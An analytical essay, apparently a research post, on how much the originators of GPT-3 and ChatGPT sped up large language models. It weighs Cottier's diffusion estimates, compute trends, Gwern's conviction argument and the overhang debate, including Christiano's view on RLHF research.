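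The remaining groups were reacting to OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's parameters private. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) dates that group's start to July 2020, when it set out to make a public replica of GPT-3. Most of its early members were software engineers and hobbyists, and they wanted outsiders to be able to examine the dangers of such a model. One of them, Connor Leahy, had already made his own copy of GPT-2. The group trained increasingly large models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-NeoX-20B, which Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, believed was then the largest dense model of its kind that anyone could download. It was still much weaker than GPT-3.

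In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match GPT-3's size and performance and to share the model with researchers who applied. They also published their training logbook, which shows how hard the work was even with GPT-3's settings to copy. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service. The loss also shot up several times, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and lower the learning rate.

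BigScience began when France awarded it time on a public supercomputer, a grant worth about €3 million. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) objected in *BLOOM* that the cost of large models had shut most researchers out of the field. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, which trained its model on text in 46 human languages. Le Scao and colleagues credited Baidu's 2017 paper, as well as OpenAI and DeepMind, with showing that performance can improve predictably with size. Baidu was slower than most to act on that finding. It published a 260-billion-parameter model in December 2021, four years after its own paper and nineteen months after GPT-3.

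None of these models is good evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Three of the six projects were started to make an open version of something OpenAI had kept closed, and would have had nothing to copy if GPT-3 had not existed.

### How the know-how spread

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities is the most careful account of how other developers came to have very large models. He distinguishes several mechanisms. In open publication, a developer releases the model itself. In replication, another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets within 2 percent of the original's performance. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better. Cottier also considered multiple discovery, which *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines loosely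 enough to include groups that drew on the same earlier work. He still thought it had played no significant part, and his estimates of delay reflect that judgement.

He found that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after 7 months, but that the first deliberate replication available to other researchers, OPT-175B, took 23 months. He counted nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B, four of them from Google and DeepMind. The others were HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG, and one each from Baidu and the Chinese server maker Inspur. He classed all nine as incremental research, and none of their developers made the parameters widely available.

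DeepMind's project probably began before GPT-3 came out, so the 7 months do not measure how fast it reacted. The 23 months may be too short, since OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, as Cottier later added. His categories also make the followers look more original than they were. He counts Jurassic-1 as incremental research because of its different shape and vocabulary, although its developers took most of their training settings from OpenAI.

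The main barrier to training very large models was computing power, followed by finding people who could use it. Cottier estimates that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. Money and skill could partly replace each other. A team with $10 million for compute could afford mistakes, so four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough. Only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have trained such a model with $2 million.

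Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up the developers who followed OpenAI, ahead of donated computing power and open-source software. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, donated the use of its GPUs to EleutherAI, partly to learn what customers training large models would need. Publicity is the hardest of the three factors to measure, and Cottier was very unsure how much it had influenced any particular leading lab. If his ranking is right, seeing that such a model was worth having mattered more to other developers than getting help to build one.

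He uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the process that made the missing parts available. OpenAI described GPT-3's design but released neither its parameters nor its training software. Other developers, each for their own reasons, then published things that were useful for building such a model, until a newcomer could assemble most of what OpenAI had kept back. The clearest example is Nvidia's code, which Naver, AI21, Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all used, several of them together with Microsoft's DeepSpeed. EleutherAI released the Pile, a large collection of training text, and Meta trained OPT-175B partly on it. People also brought experience from earlier projects. Two of the Nvidia engineers behind Megatron-LM contributed to BLOOM, as did Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2.

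The engineering half of this cascade began before GPT-3. Nvidia had published its code eight months before the GPT-3 paper, and Microsoft had described DeepSpeed by February 2020. Chips were also improving independently of OpenAI. Cottier estimates that the final training run for OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, a seventh of his figure for GPT-3 two years earlier, mainly because Meta had newer GPUs. Without the originators, a company in 2022 would therefore still have had good tools and much cheaper training, but no published example showing that the result was worth even $1.7 million.

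### When the industry committed its money

By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself. He thought their final training runs had mostly cost between $1 million and $10 million. Even at $10 million each, tripled to allow for experiments and failed runs, the models would have cost about $400 million worldwide over more than two years. Many developers had taken up the idea, but few had put a large share of their money into it.

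Nvidia's sales are a rough measure of the change, because most developers outside Google trained on its chips. The table shows Nvidia's data-centre revenue, from its annual reports.

| Year ending in January | Revenue | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.0 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.7 billion | 124% |
| 2022 | $10.6 billion | 58% |
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | 41% |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | 217% |
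| 2025 | $115.2 billion | 142% |

Growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales slowed in the two years after GPT-3's debut, and then sales more than tripled in the first full year after ChatGPT. The figures include chips for other uses, and the jump in the year to January 2021 came partly from Nvidia's purchase of a networking company. Even so, if GPT-3 alone had convinced the industry to commit to scale, sales should have grown much faster in 2022. Spending on whole data centres took longer to rise. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $31.5 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024.

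A few organizations had committed to very large models before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much more capable successor to GPT-3, in August 2022, before it knew how the public would react to a chatbot. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022. In October, the press reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI, and the deal followed in January 2023, reportedly for $10 billion. ChatGPT cannot have started those talks, though it may well have affected their outcome.

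After GPT-3, perhaps a dozen developers decided that a very large model was worth trying. After ChatGPT, investors and the heads of the largest technology companies decided that falling behind in such models threatened their business. If the commitment to scale means this later decision, the originators influenced it mostly through ChatGPT, which they had no direct part in building.

### The rumour about Anthropic

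The originators who left OpenAI to found Anthropic may have hastened ChatGPT's release by competing with OpenAI. In February 2023 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had rushed ChatGPT out because they feared that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. That November, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that, according to rumours inside OpenAI, the rival was Anthropic.

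Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but the rumour had some basis. Anthropic has since said that it trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI also wanted feedback from users before it launched GPT-4, a reason unrelated to Anthropic.

Even if the story is entirely true, the effect on timing was small. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, and customers could use it through the same chat interface. Without a rival to worry about, the company would probably still have had its public success by that spring, with a better model. A few months matter in a race, but they are far less than the years between GPT-3 and the surge in spending.

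### How far ChatGPT depended on GPT-3

OpenAI said it built ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT depended on GPT-3 both for its method and as a product. Before ChatGPT's release that year, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's judgements of its answers, and OpenAI described ChatGPT as its sibling. Many of the requests in InstructGPT's training data came from customers of the GPT-3 service.

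InstructGPT also shows that size was only part of what made ChatGPT appealing. Human raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Staff who had stayed at OpenAI did most of this work, but Anthropic founders Amodei and Brown had contributed to its origins by co-writing two of the early papers on training models with human feedback, in 2017 and 2019.

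Offering a large model as a chatbot was not enough to set off a rush of investment either. In August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on the web for Americans to try. It was based on OPT-175B and was as large as GPT-3. ChatGPT may have done better because it was better trained on human feedback or changed the subject less often. Whatever the reason, Meta could not have matched it just by copying GPT-3's published design.

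Character.AI is the best evidence that a popular chatbot would have appeared without OpenAI. Shazeer and De Freitas opened it to everyone in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Their interest in chatbots came from their work on Meena at Google, not from OpenAI. Character.AI soon attracted millions of users, mostly for conversation with invented characters, so without ChatGPT, investors might have thought of entertainment before replacing office work.

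## Estimates of how much later the commitment to scale would have come

Any chatbot that might have taken ChatGPT's place, such as Character.AI, needed a capable language model. How long investors would have waited without OpenAI therefore depends first on when someone else would have trained a model like GPT-3. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than trends in the field suggested, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months. He also estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at Google and DeepMind by 6 months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

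The 11-month figure measures how far OpenAI was ahead of the field, and the 6-month figure measures how much OpenAI changed what two rivals did. The size of a company's lead does not determine how much it influences others. Both figures concern training runs of roughly GPT-3's size, not the much larger spending that followed ChatGPT.

### How early GPT-3 came

Cottier got the 11 months by averaging the results of three methods. For one, he took Epoch AI's data on training compute, kept only models published before GPT-3, and extended the trend until it reached GPT-3's 3E+23 FLOP. That date depends on which models determine the trend, so he tried five versions and gave each a weight.

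| Models that determine the trend | Growth in compute per year | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 6.3 times | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years only | 13 times | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, whole deep learning era | – | 33 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, recent years only | 2.5 times | 75 | 0.1 |
| Unusually large models only | 2 times | 22 | 0.1 |

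The weighted average is 25 months, which would put a model like GPT-3 in June 2022. But these trends mostly describe typical models, which reach a given amount of compute long after the first model does, and GPT-3 was the most expensive language model of its time.

Cottier's next method allows for this. He noticed that language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted for their date. Google's Meena, for example, used eleven times as much in January 2020. He therefore estimated when the language trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got late July 2020, only 2 months after the GPT-3 paper. The trend grows 6.3 times a year, so it takes 15 months to grow tenfold, which accounts for the difference between this estimate and the 17 months in the table's first row.

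The remaining method was to ask someone. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". He counted this as 12 months. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

The weights are Cottier's own judgement, and the result is sensitive to them.

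| Change to the calculation | Months early |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Equal weights for the three methods | 13.0 |
| No average trend | 4.9 |
| No allowance for models far above the trend | 19.8 |
| No researcher's remark | 10.6 |
| Average trend without the 75-month result | 9.2 |
| Average trend from language models only | 7.7 |

Cottier's interval is too narrow. Two of the three numbers he averaged, 2 and 25, lie outside his range of 5 to 17 months. He gave each method a margin of 10 months either way, and the average has a smaller margin only if the errors are independent and partly cancel out:

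10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6 months

But two of the methods use the same data and partly the same trend, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too. Cottier acknowledges this and says the interval should probably be wider. If the errors did not cancel at all, the range would be about 1 to 21 months.

The margin of 10 months is also too small, because it is only one standard deviation of the results in the first table, leaving out the 75-month result. In a normal distribution, one standard deviation either way covers about 68 percent of cases, and a 90 percent interval needs 1.64. With both corrections, GPT-3 could have come anywhere from about 5 months late to 27 months early. Cottier's central figure may still be about right, but his data do not rule out that GPT-3 was on schedule.

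The researcher's remark is also a weak input because it is one person's impression and concerns GPT-3's effect on other laboratories, which is the subject of Cottier's 6-month estimate. Cottier himself says the remark is not directly about when people expected GPT-3.

OpenAI's lead in building GPT-3 may have been longer than its 11-month lead in announcing it. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that the model finished training in October 2019 and that OpenAI could have published the paper four months sooner than it did. If so, OpenAI was about 15 months ahead in building the model.

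### A check against newer compute data

Epoch AI has since added many models to its data and revised some of its estimates. It now lists 26 language models from the year before GPT-3, with a median training compute of about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 500 times as much. In the version of the data Cottier used, GPT-3 was only about 14 times above the language trend. At the growth rate he used, a typical model would need about 40 months to catch up with GPT-3 based on the newer data, instead of 17.

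The list includes many small academic models, which pull the typical figure down. This can more than double the method's estimate, even though GPT-3 has not become more surprising since 2022. The method is therefore a poor guide to when a rich company would have trained a large model.

The record for the largest training run is a better guide, because adding small models does not affect it. In October 2019 DeepMind published AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and Google published T5. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaStar took 1.1E+23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total, and that training T5 took 3.3E+22. The table shows when each record would have reached GPT-3's compute at various rates of growth. The rates come from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, which calculated two of them from models released before GPT-3.

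| Starting point | Growth per year | Basis of the growth rate | Reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 6.9 times | Ten largest models at any time, 2010 to mid-2020 | May 2020 | 0 |
| AlphaStar | 3.2 times | All notable models, 2010 to mid-2020 | September 2020 | 4 |
| T5 | 9.5 times | Notable language models, 2017 to 2024 | October 2020 | 5 |
| T5 | 6.9 times | Ten largest models at any time, 2010 to mid-2020 | December 2020 | 7 |
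| T5 | 3.2 times | All notable models, 2010 to mid-2020 | September 2021 | 16 |

GPT-3 was about on time compared with the largest training runs in any part of AI, but probably several months early, and perhaps more than a year, compared with other language models. Starting from Meena, which used as much compute as AlphaStar, would shorten the language-model estimate, but Meena was a chatbot trained repeatedly on the same conversations.

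OpenAI was unusual in spending so much on predicting text, but it did not need to be unusually rich to do so, since DeepMind was already spending money on this scale to play a video game. In Epoch AI's analysis, compute for the largest language models grew very fast until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Growth then slowed to about five times a year. The date of the slowdown is uncertain, with estimates ranging from April 2019 to December 2021.

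AlphaStar is also a safer comparison than DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero of 2017, because estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ widely. Gwern used OpenAI's estimate, which is about half of GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI now lists 6.5E+20 FLOP, about 250 times less, though that figure may not count the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce training data. DeepMind therefore may not have come close to GPT-3's compute in 2017.

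Counting parameters instead of compute gives an answer close to Cottier's. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) found that model sizes grew about eightfold a year from 2018. At that rate, the largest model size would have risen from Microsoft's 17 billion parameters in February 2020 to GPT-3's 175 billion in March 2021, 10 months after the GPT-3 paper. However, the growth rate includes GPT-3 and the models that followed it, so the delay without OpenAI might have been longer.

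The same study found that nearly all models from 2018 to 2022 had either fewer than 20 billion parameters or more than 70 billion. If other developers had been following a steady trend, some should have built models in between. The gap makes more sense if many were trying to match or beat GPT-3. However, splitting a model across many more machines may also have been worthwhile only for a big increase in size.

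Overall, the newer data suggest that the first run of GPT-3's size came somewhat less than 11 months early, perhaps half a year to a year. This estimate doesn't show what would have happened without GPT-3.

### How far GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind

Cottier had no separate data for his 6-month estimate, so he adjusted the 11-month figure by judgement. He assumed that a model that arrives surprisingly early speeds up others by about as much time as it was early. He lowered the figure because the compute trend did not fully reflect the growing interest in pretrained language models after GPT-1 and BERT in 2018. He also lowered it because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on such models, did not think GPT-3 had surprised leading researchers, though it was "impressive from an engineering point of view". He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google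 and DeepMind had been planning.

Turc thought somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale and that Google could have done it before OpenAI, but could not guess when and did not know whether Google would have made it a priority. Geoffrey Irving, by contrast, remarked that GPT-3 gave DeepMind's project an organizational push. The researcher who spoke of "about a year" also influenced both of Cottier's estimates, so that researcher's impression is counted twice.

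Epoch AI's data can hardly test this estimate. The compute used for the largest models from Google and DeepMind grew about fivefold a year from 2012 to 2024, and Epoch AI found no clear break around 2020. At that rate, moving a project forward by six months changes its compute by a factor of only 2.2. That shift would be undetectable, because individual models are often ten times above or below a trend. Even an 18-month shift, a factor of 11, could be hard to detect with so few large models.

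In his research for Rethink Priorities, Cottier also estimates that another developer would have taken 6 months, again with an interval of 1 to 18, to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws if OpenAI had not published them. Counting from May 2020, that would be November 2020. DeepMind had GPT-3's example to encourage it and did not finish Gopher, the first better model, until December 2020, so a rival without that example would hardly have finished sooner.

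The figure makes more sense as a delay to Gopher, which DeepMind would then have finished in about June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper, with a range from January 2021 to June 2022. Cottier's 11-month estimate implies a similar date, April 2021. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because he derived one estimate from the other. Another team could have published the scaling laws within 6 months, since fitting curves to small models doesn't require a giant training run.

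These calculations assume that no other developer had a secret model like GPT-3 in May 2020. A laboratory that finished a few weeks after OpenAI might have held back its paper and done more work to avoid looking like an imitator. Cottier thought this less than 50 percent likely, because the extra work should have taken under six months and no such paper appeared in that time. The lack of a paper is weaker evidence than he supposed, since DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year. But no former employee of Google or DeepMind seems to have described such a model since, though people at both companies have had good reason to mention one.

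### The argument for a delay of years

Gwern expected a much longer delay. In August 2020 he took part in an online discussion about whether OpenAI was making AI more dangerous by scaling up its models. He argued that research of this kind happens only when money and conviction, multiplied together, exceed some threshold:

resources × conviction > threshold

If conviction, which he called "fanaticism", is very low, a project has to become almost free before anyone tries it. His example was AlexNet. Many companies could have afforded to train a large image classifier years earlier, and would have profited from it, but nobody did until the hardware cost about $1,000.

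Gwern pointed out that 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a new dense model even as large as Microsoft's, and took this as evidence that few were yet convinced of the scaling hypothesis.

His most direct opponent thought companies did not need to believe in the scaling hypothesis, because they could see that bigger models worked better and could easily justify a budget of under $5 million by the ordinary commercial benefits. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built its own mainly to test software. As hardware got cheaper and the market grew, others would reach OpenAI's scale gradually, through successive papers. The same participant doubted the analogy with AlexNet, because it is hard to be fanatical about a method that has no results yet, and deep learning already had many results by 2020.

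Gwern and his opponent disagreed less about the length of the delay than about its importance. The opponent put it at "a handful of years" at most and considered that short. Gwern answered that a handful of years could determine who builds general AI first, and was a large part of the time remaining if general AI was close.

Gwern's evidence was already weak when he wrote. According to Cottier, Meta's replication of GPT-3 took 78 days from the start of the project to a finished model, with better chips and software than anyone had in 2020. Meta took about four more months to publish it. A developer that started on the day it read the GPT-3 paper could not have been expected to announce anything by day 86.

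His forecast that few would follow proved wrong. By May 2022, according to Epoch AI's table, AI21 Labs, Inspur, Baidu, Google, DeepMind, Meta, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all published language models that used more compute than GPT-3. The first was Jurassic-1, in August 2021. Money had clearly not been the obstacle for most of these developers.

But these companies had all seen GPT-3, so their models do not show that Gwern was wrong about a world without it. His formula can even explain why they followed so quickly, if they already had the resources and GPT-3 raised their conviction. Cottier estimates a much shorter delay but agrees with Gwern about the cause. He thinks GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for it when others, especially Google, were not.

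Compute prices give a rough estimate of how long a lack of conviction could have delayed another GPT-3. Suppose no company would ever have spent more on a language model's training run than the largest one before GPT-3 had cost. Another GPT-3 would then have had to wait until the same money bought enough compute. Cottier estimates that Meta's copy cost a seventh as much as GPT-3 had two years earlier, an unusually fast fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a slower rate, with computing performance per dollar growing by 49 percent a year since 2023. The table uses both rates.

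| Most that anyone would pay | If prices fall sevenfold in two years | If performance per dollar grows 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of Meena, about a third of GPT-3's compute | Early 2021 | August 2022 |
| The cost of Microsoft's model, about a twentieth | Early 2023 | 2027 |

The result depends mostly on whether Meena counts as a precedent. Google paid for it as a chatbot, and a manager who had approved it might still have refused the same budget for a general text predictor. If Meena counts, even companies with no new enthusiasm for scale would have reached GPT-3's compute within about two years; otherwise, Gwern's delay of years is possible. Assuming fixed budgets is pessimistic, however, because spending on language models had been rising quickly before GPT-3. DeepMind had also started its own project, although nobody has said how large a model it first intended. A delay of more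 than two or three years therefore seems unlikely for a single run of GPT-3's size.

Gwern's argument is more convincing for the commitment to scale. Training one large model because it has become cheap does not commit a company to spending far more on the next. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times as much as GPT-3. At the two rates in the table, GPT-4's training cost would have taken between four and ten years to fall to GPT-3's. OpenAI finished GPT-4's training 27 months after the GPT-3 paper because it had increased its budget, a decision that cheap chips alone could not have caused.

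Even Gwern, who later wrote the best-known defence of scaling, doubted in early 2020 that spending would continue to rise. He had expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and the earlier models had made him think that returns were starting to diminish and that a larger model might be hard to justify. A finance department probably had more doubts than he did. Somebody had to build a model of about GPT-3's size and show that the gains continued before a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars could look reasonable.

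### What the estimates imply for the three imagined histories

Cottier's estimates best fit a scenario in which OpenAI builds GPT-3 but keeps it secret. His 6-month figure estimates how much knowing about GPT-3 sped up the two companies most likely to build the next such model. But he could not tell whether that effect came from inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity in July. If OpenAI had withheld only the paper and still sold access to the model, the delay might have been much shorter than 6 months. If it had hidden everything, rumours would probably still have reached its rivals, since people at leading laboratories told Cottier that such leaks happen. Smaller developers that copied GPT-3's published settings, such as AI21, would have lost more time than DeepMind.

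The 11-month estimate is probably too low for a world in which OpenAI never existed, because it removes GPT-3 but keeps OpenAI's earlier work, on which the trend partly depends. The data include GPT-2, an 8.3-billion-parameter Nvidia model that copied GPT-2's design, and a Microsoft model that used Nvidia's code. Without these, language models would have started from a lower point and perhaps grown more slowly. T5 would very likely still have existed, and at the slowest growth rate used above, its successors would have reached GPT-3's compute 16 months after GPT-3 did. A delay of one to three years is a reasonable guess, though it could have been shorter if Amodei, Sutskever and their colleagues had worked at Google and obtained enough chips.

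The estimates are least informative for the case in which only the future founders of Anthropic were missing. They are based on other developers' models and outsiders' opinions, not on evidence of what Radford, Sutskever and Brockman would have done at OpenAI without the Amodeis, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish. The 11 months are at most a loose upper limit, because the outside competition would have been the same and OpenAI could also have committed to scale, with its own chips and very probably its own version of GPT-2. Even this limit assumes that the founders contributed little to the growth before GPT-3, although Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2.

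OpenAI remained committed to scale after the founders left. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, its largest training run grew by about 4.5 times a year, in line with the rest of the industry. But this does not establish how soon OpenAI would have committed to scale without the founders, because the people who stayed could build on GPT-3. Without the founders, they would have had to start with GPT-2 and argue for the money themselves.

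## Whether a later start would have been followed by faster progress

A later start would not necessarily have delayed all later progress by the same amount. If nobody had trained a model like GPT-3 until 2021, the same money would have bought a larger model because chips would have been cheaper, and the latecomers might have caught up within a few years. This is the overhang argument, where an overhang is a stock of affordable computing power that nobody has yet used for training and that allows a sudden jump once someone uses it. If the argument is right, the originators affected the date of the first very large model more than the dates of its more capable successors.

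### How latecomers could catch up

The argument assumes that chips keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains large models. It also assumes that a developer can go straight to a very large model without building intermediate sizes first, and that companies will pay for one as soon as they understand why it would be useful.

*Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay posted in July 2020, claimed that the world was already in this position. Its author estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for computing and perhaps another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and a similar amount on buildings and equipment, so any of them could have put $1 billion into a model 100 times larger. There was also room to cut the cost of computing. The $5 million estimate assumed about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, but the best-value graphics card of the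 time could in theory do the same work for $25. The author doubted that anyone could get close to that figure, but expected GPT-3 to prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times its size within months.

A worked example shows how much of a one-year delay cheaper chips would recover. Assume that computing performance per dollar grows by 50 percent a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure, and that companies triple the budget of their largest training run every year. Training compute then grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year, about as fast as OpenAI's largest runs grew between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Let the first large run use 1 unit of compute. If it happens on time, the largest run a year later uses 4.5 units. If it happens a year late on the same budget, it uses only 1.5. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, the remaining delay is

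log(4.5 / 1.5) / log(4.5) ≈ 0.73 years

or about nine months. Cheaper chips have recovered only three months, and if compute grows equally fast from then on, the other nine months are never recovered. The table varies the assumptions about the late first run.

| Late first run | Compute, compared with 4.5 for an on-time start | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget, chips no cheaper | 1 | 12 months |
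| Same budget, chips 50 percent better value | 1.5 | 9 months |
| Twice the budget, better chips | 3 | 3 months |
| Three times the budget, better chips | 4.5 | None |
| Five times the budget, better chips | 7.5 | 4 months ahead |

The result depends much more on budgets than on chips. Latecomers catch up fully only if they spend more at the start than the pioneers did or raise their budgets faster afterwards. If they quadrupled their budgets every year instead of tripling them, closing the gap would take nearly four years.

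A limit on spending would also eventually remove the delay. A budget that starts at $5 million and triples every year reaches $1 billion after 4.8 years, or after 5.8 years with the late start. If no company could spend more than $1 billion, both histories would have the same compute once the later one reached that limit. The late start would postpone only what AI can do within the limit.

### Whether companies would have jumped

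The years after GPT-3 are a fair test of the assumption about budgets, because large companies had the money and OpenAI had published the result. But no company trained a model 100 times larger within months. Nine months after posting the essay, its author wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". The author had dropped everything to work on AI safety after GPT-3 and had assumed this reaction was fairly typical, but knew of nobody else who had. Convincing the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than expected.

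Google's PaLM came 23 months after GPT-3 and used about eight times as much compute. OpenAI took 27 months to finish GPT-4, which used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. In the meantime, Gwern wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, several organizations had "done their own GPT-3s". Most followers first tried to match OpenAI, even though some could have afforded far more compute. If GPT-3 had appeared a year later, the followers' directors would probably have taken about as long to decide, and most of the year's delay would have remained.

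ChatGPT is the best evidence that a later start would have been followed by faster progress. Investment rose very quickly once the public could use a good chatbot, which shows that spending, at least, can jump when enough people are convinced. But OpenAI built ChatGPT after two years of work with GPT-3 and its customers, and a late developer might have needed a similar period before it had anything as convincing to show.

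Richer labs that started later could have moved faster than OpenAI. One participant in an online discussion pointed out that DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had built GPT-3 first, much more powerful systems might have followed the discovery sooner. DeepMind's actual response to GPT-3 was more modest: it trained Gopher with about twice GPT-3's compute, then used no more than that for Chinchilla.

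### Engineering skill and the supply of chips

Going straight to a very large model would also have been technically difficult. *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimates that GPT-3 needed about 500 GPUs for a year and that a model 1,000 times larger would need 500,000. It suggests that engineers could probably make that many chips work together, but that testing them might take longer than a few months. Training of Meta's copy of GPT-3 broke down repeatedly on about a thousand GPUs, even with OpenAI's published settings. Engineers learn to prevent such failures largely by running into them. A commenter on the essay recalled, without being sure of the figure, that the second version of OpenAI's Dota program cost about a fifth as much to train as the first.

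Some of this experience did not depend on OpenAI's language models. Nvidia and Google were writing software for splitting networks across chips before GPT-3, and would presumably have kept improving it. Researchers were also inventing better designs that nobody had yet tried at full size. In one informal test mentioned in the comments, a version of XLNet, a 2019 language model, learned from examples in its prompt about as well as a version of GPT-3 with more than ten times as many parameters. A developer that started later could therefore have had better methods and cheaper chips, but it would still have had to learn which methods worked at scale.

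The assumption that chips would have improved anyway is sound for a short delay around 2020. By the essay's estimate, the GPUs for GPT-3 amounted to about 1 percent of Nvidia's sales to data centres in one quarter. Gamers and other customers were paying for most of the progress, so chips would have improved almost as fast without GPT-3.

The case for faster progress after a later start is much weaker if the delay also postponed the boom after ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) points out that AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for Google's TPUs, so less AI development should mean slower progress in chips. Supply matters as well as price. If GPT-3 took 1 percent of the chips sold in a quarter, a run 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's output, and several companies attempting one at the same time would have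 run out of chips. Manufacturers expand production when they expect orders, so without earlier demand for giant models, there would not have been enough chips when someone wanted to train one.

### Other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological change, searched several hundred graphs for technologies that had stalled for an outside reason and then caught up with their old trend because of better components. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work but also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could get only after 1958. When drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the earlier trend.

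This is useful evidence against assuming that catch-up is normal, but the study covered pauses imposed by governments or wars. Several of its explanations do not apply to a late discovery. For example, legislators seldom lift a ban completely, and bans drive away investors and talent, but without the originators, nobody would have banned large language models.

A late discovery is more like a pause with a technical cause, which AI Impacts deliberately excluded. Progress in optical cables slowed when the next generation needed three changes at once, then sped up and returned to its previous trend. Deep learning may be another case. Gwern pointed out that many companies could have afforded something like AlexNet years before 2012, but once it existed, the largest training runs grew far faster than chips improved. So a field can move very quickly after a late start, although this does not show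 that it reached any particular ability as early as it would have if it had started sooner.

### Christiano's argument about early and late progress

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) used the overhang argument to defend his work at OpenAI on training models with people's judgements of their output. He worked on this from 2017 to the start of 2021, at first with Dario Amodei as his manager. Critics said the research had made AI more useful and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been slower at first but "faster and more abrupt" once they noticed their mistake.

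Christiano made the same argument about scale: people who slow scaling down should expect it to go faster later, from a lower level of spending. He would much rather that the training run for the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because companies would already be close to the most they could afford instead of being able to quickly build something ten times larger. He also believes that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous, so he values time then more than time earlier. He concluded that these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay.

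He later put illustrative numbers on this in a discussion with Conjecture, an AI safety company. Making AI look better a year sooner might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chips, training engineers and developing products all take time. The world would lose a year early on and get half a year back later. If a late year is worth twice as much as an early one, the two cancel out:

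share of the time recovered × value of a late year compared with an early one = 1

In the worked example above, cheaper chips recover only 0.27 of a year, so a late year would have to be worth about 3.7 times as much as an early one.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) argues that people often confuse the claim that a pause would do harm with the claim that it would help less than expected. Christiano made the second claim, and did not claim that speeding up AI is good on balance. He thought faster progress had probably been beneficial until around GPT-3 and harmful since, and that the world would be better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010.

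Christiano's main critic in the comments thought he was underestimating how much one product could change. The critic believed that the training method was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI and a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had such an effect because people had not realized how good language models already were, and that they would have learned this soon enough from GPT-4. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and worried even more about the number of companies in the race.

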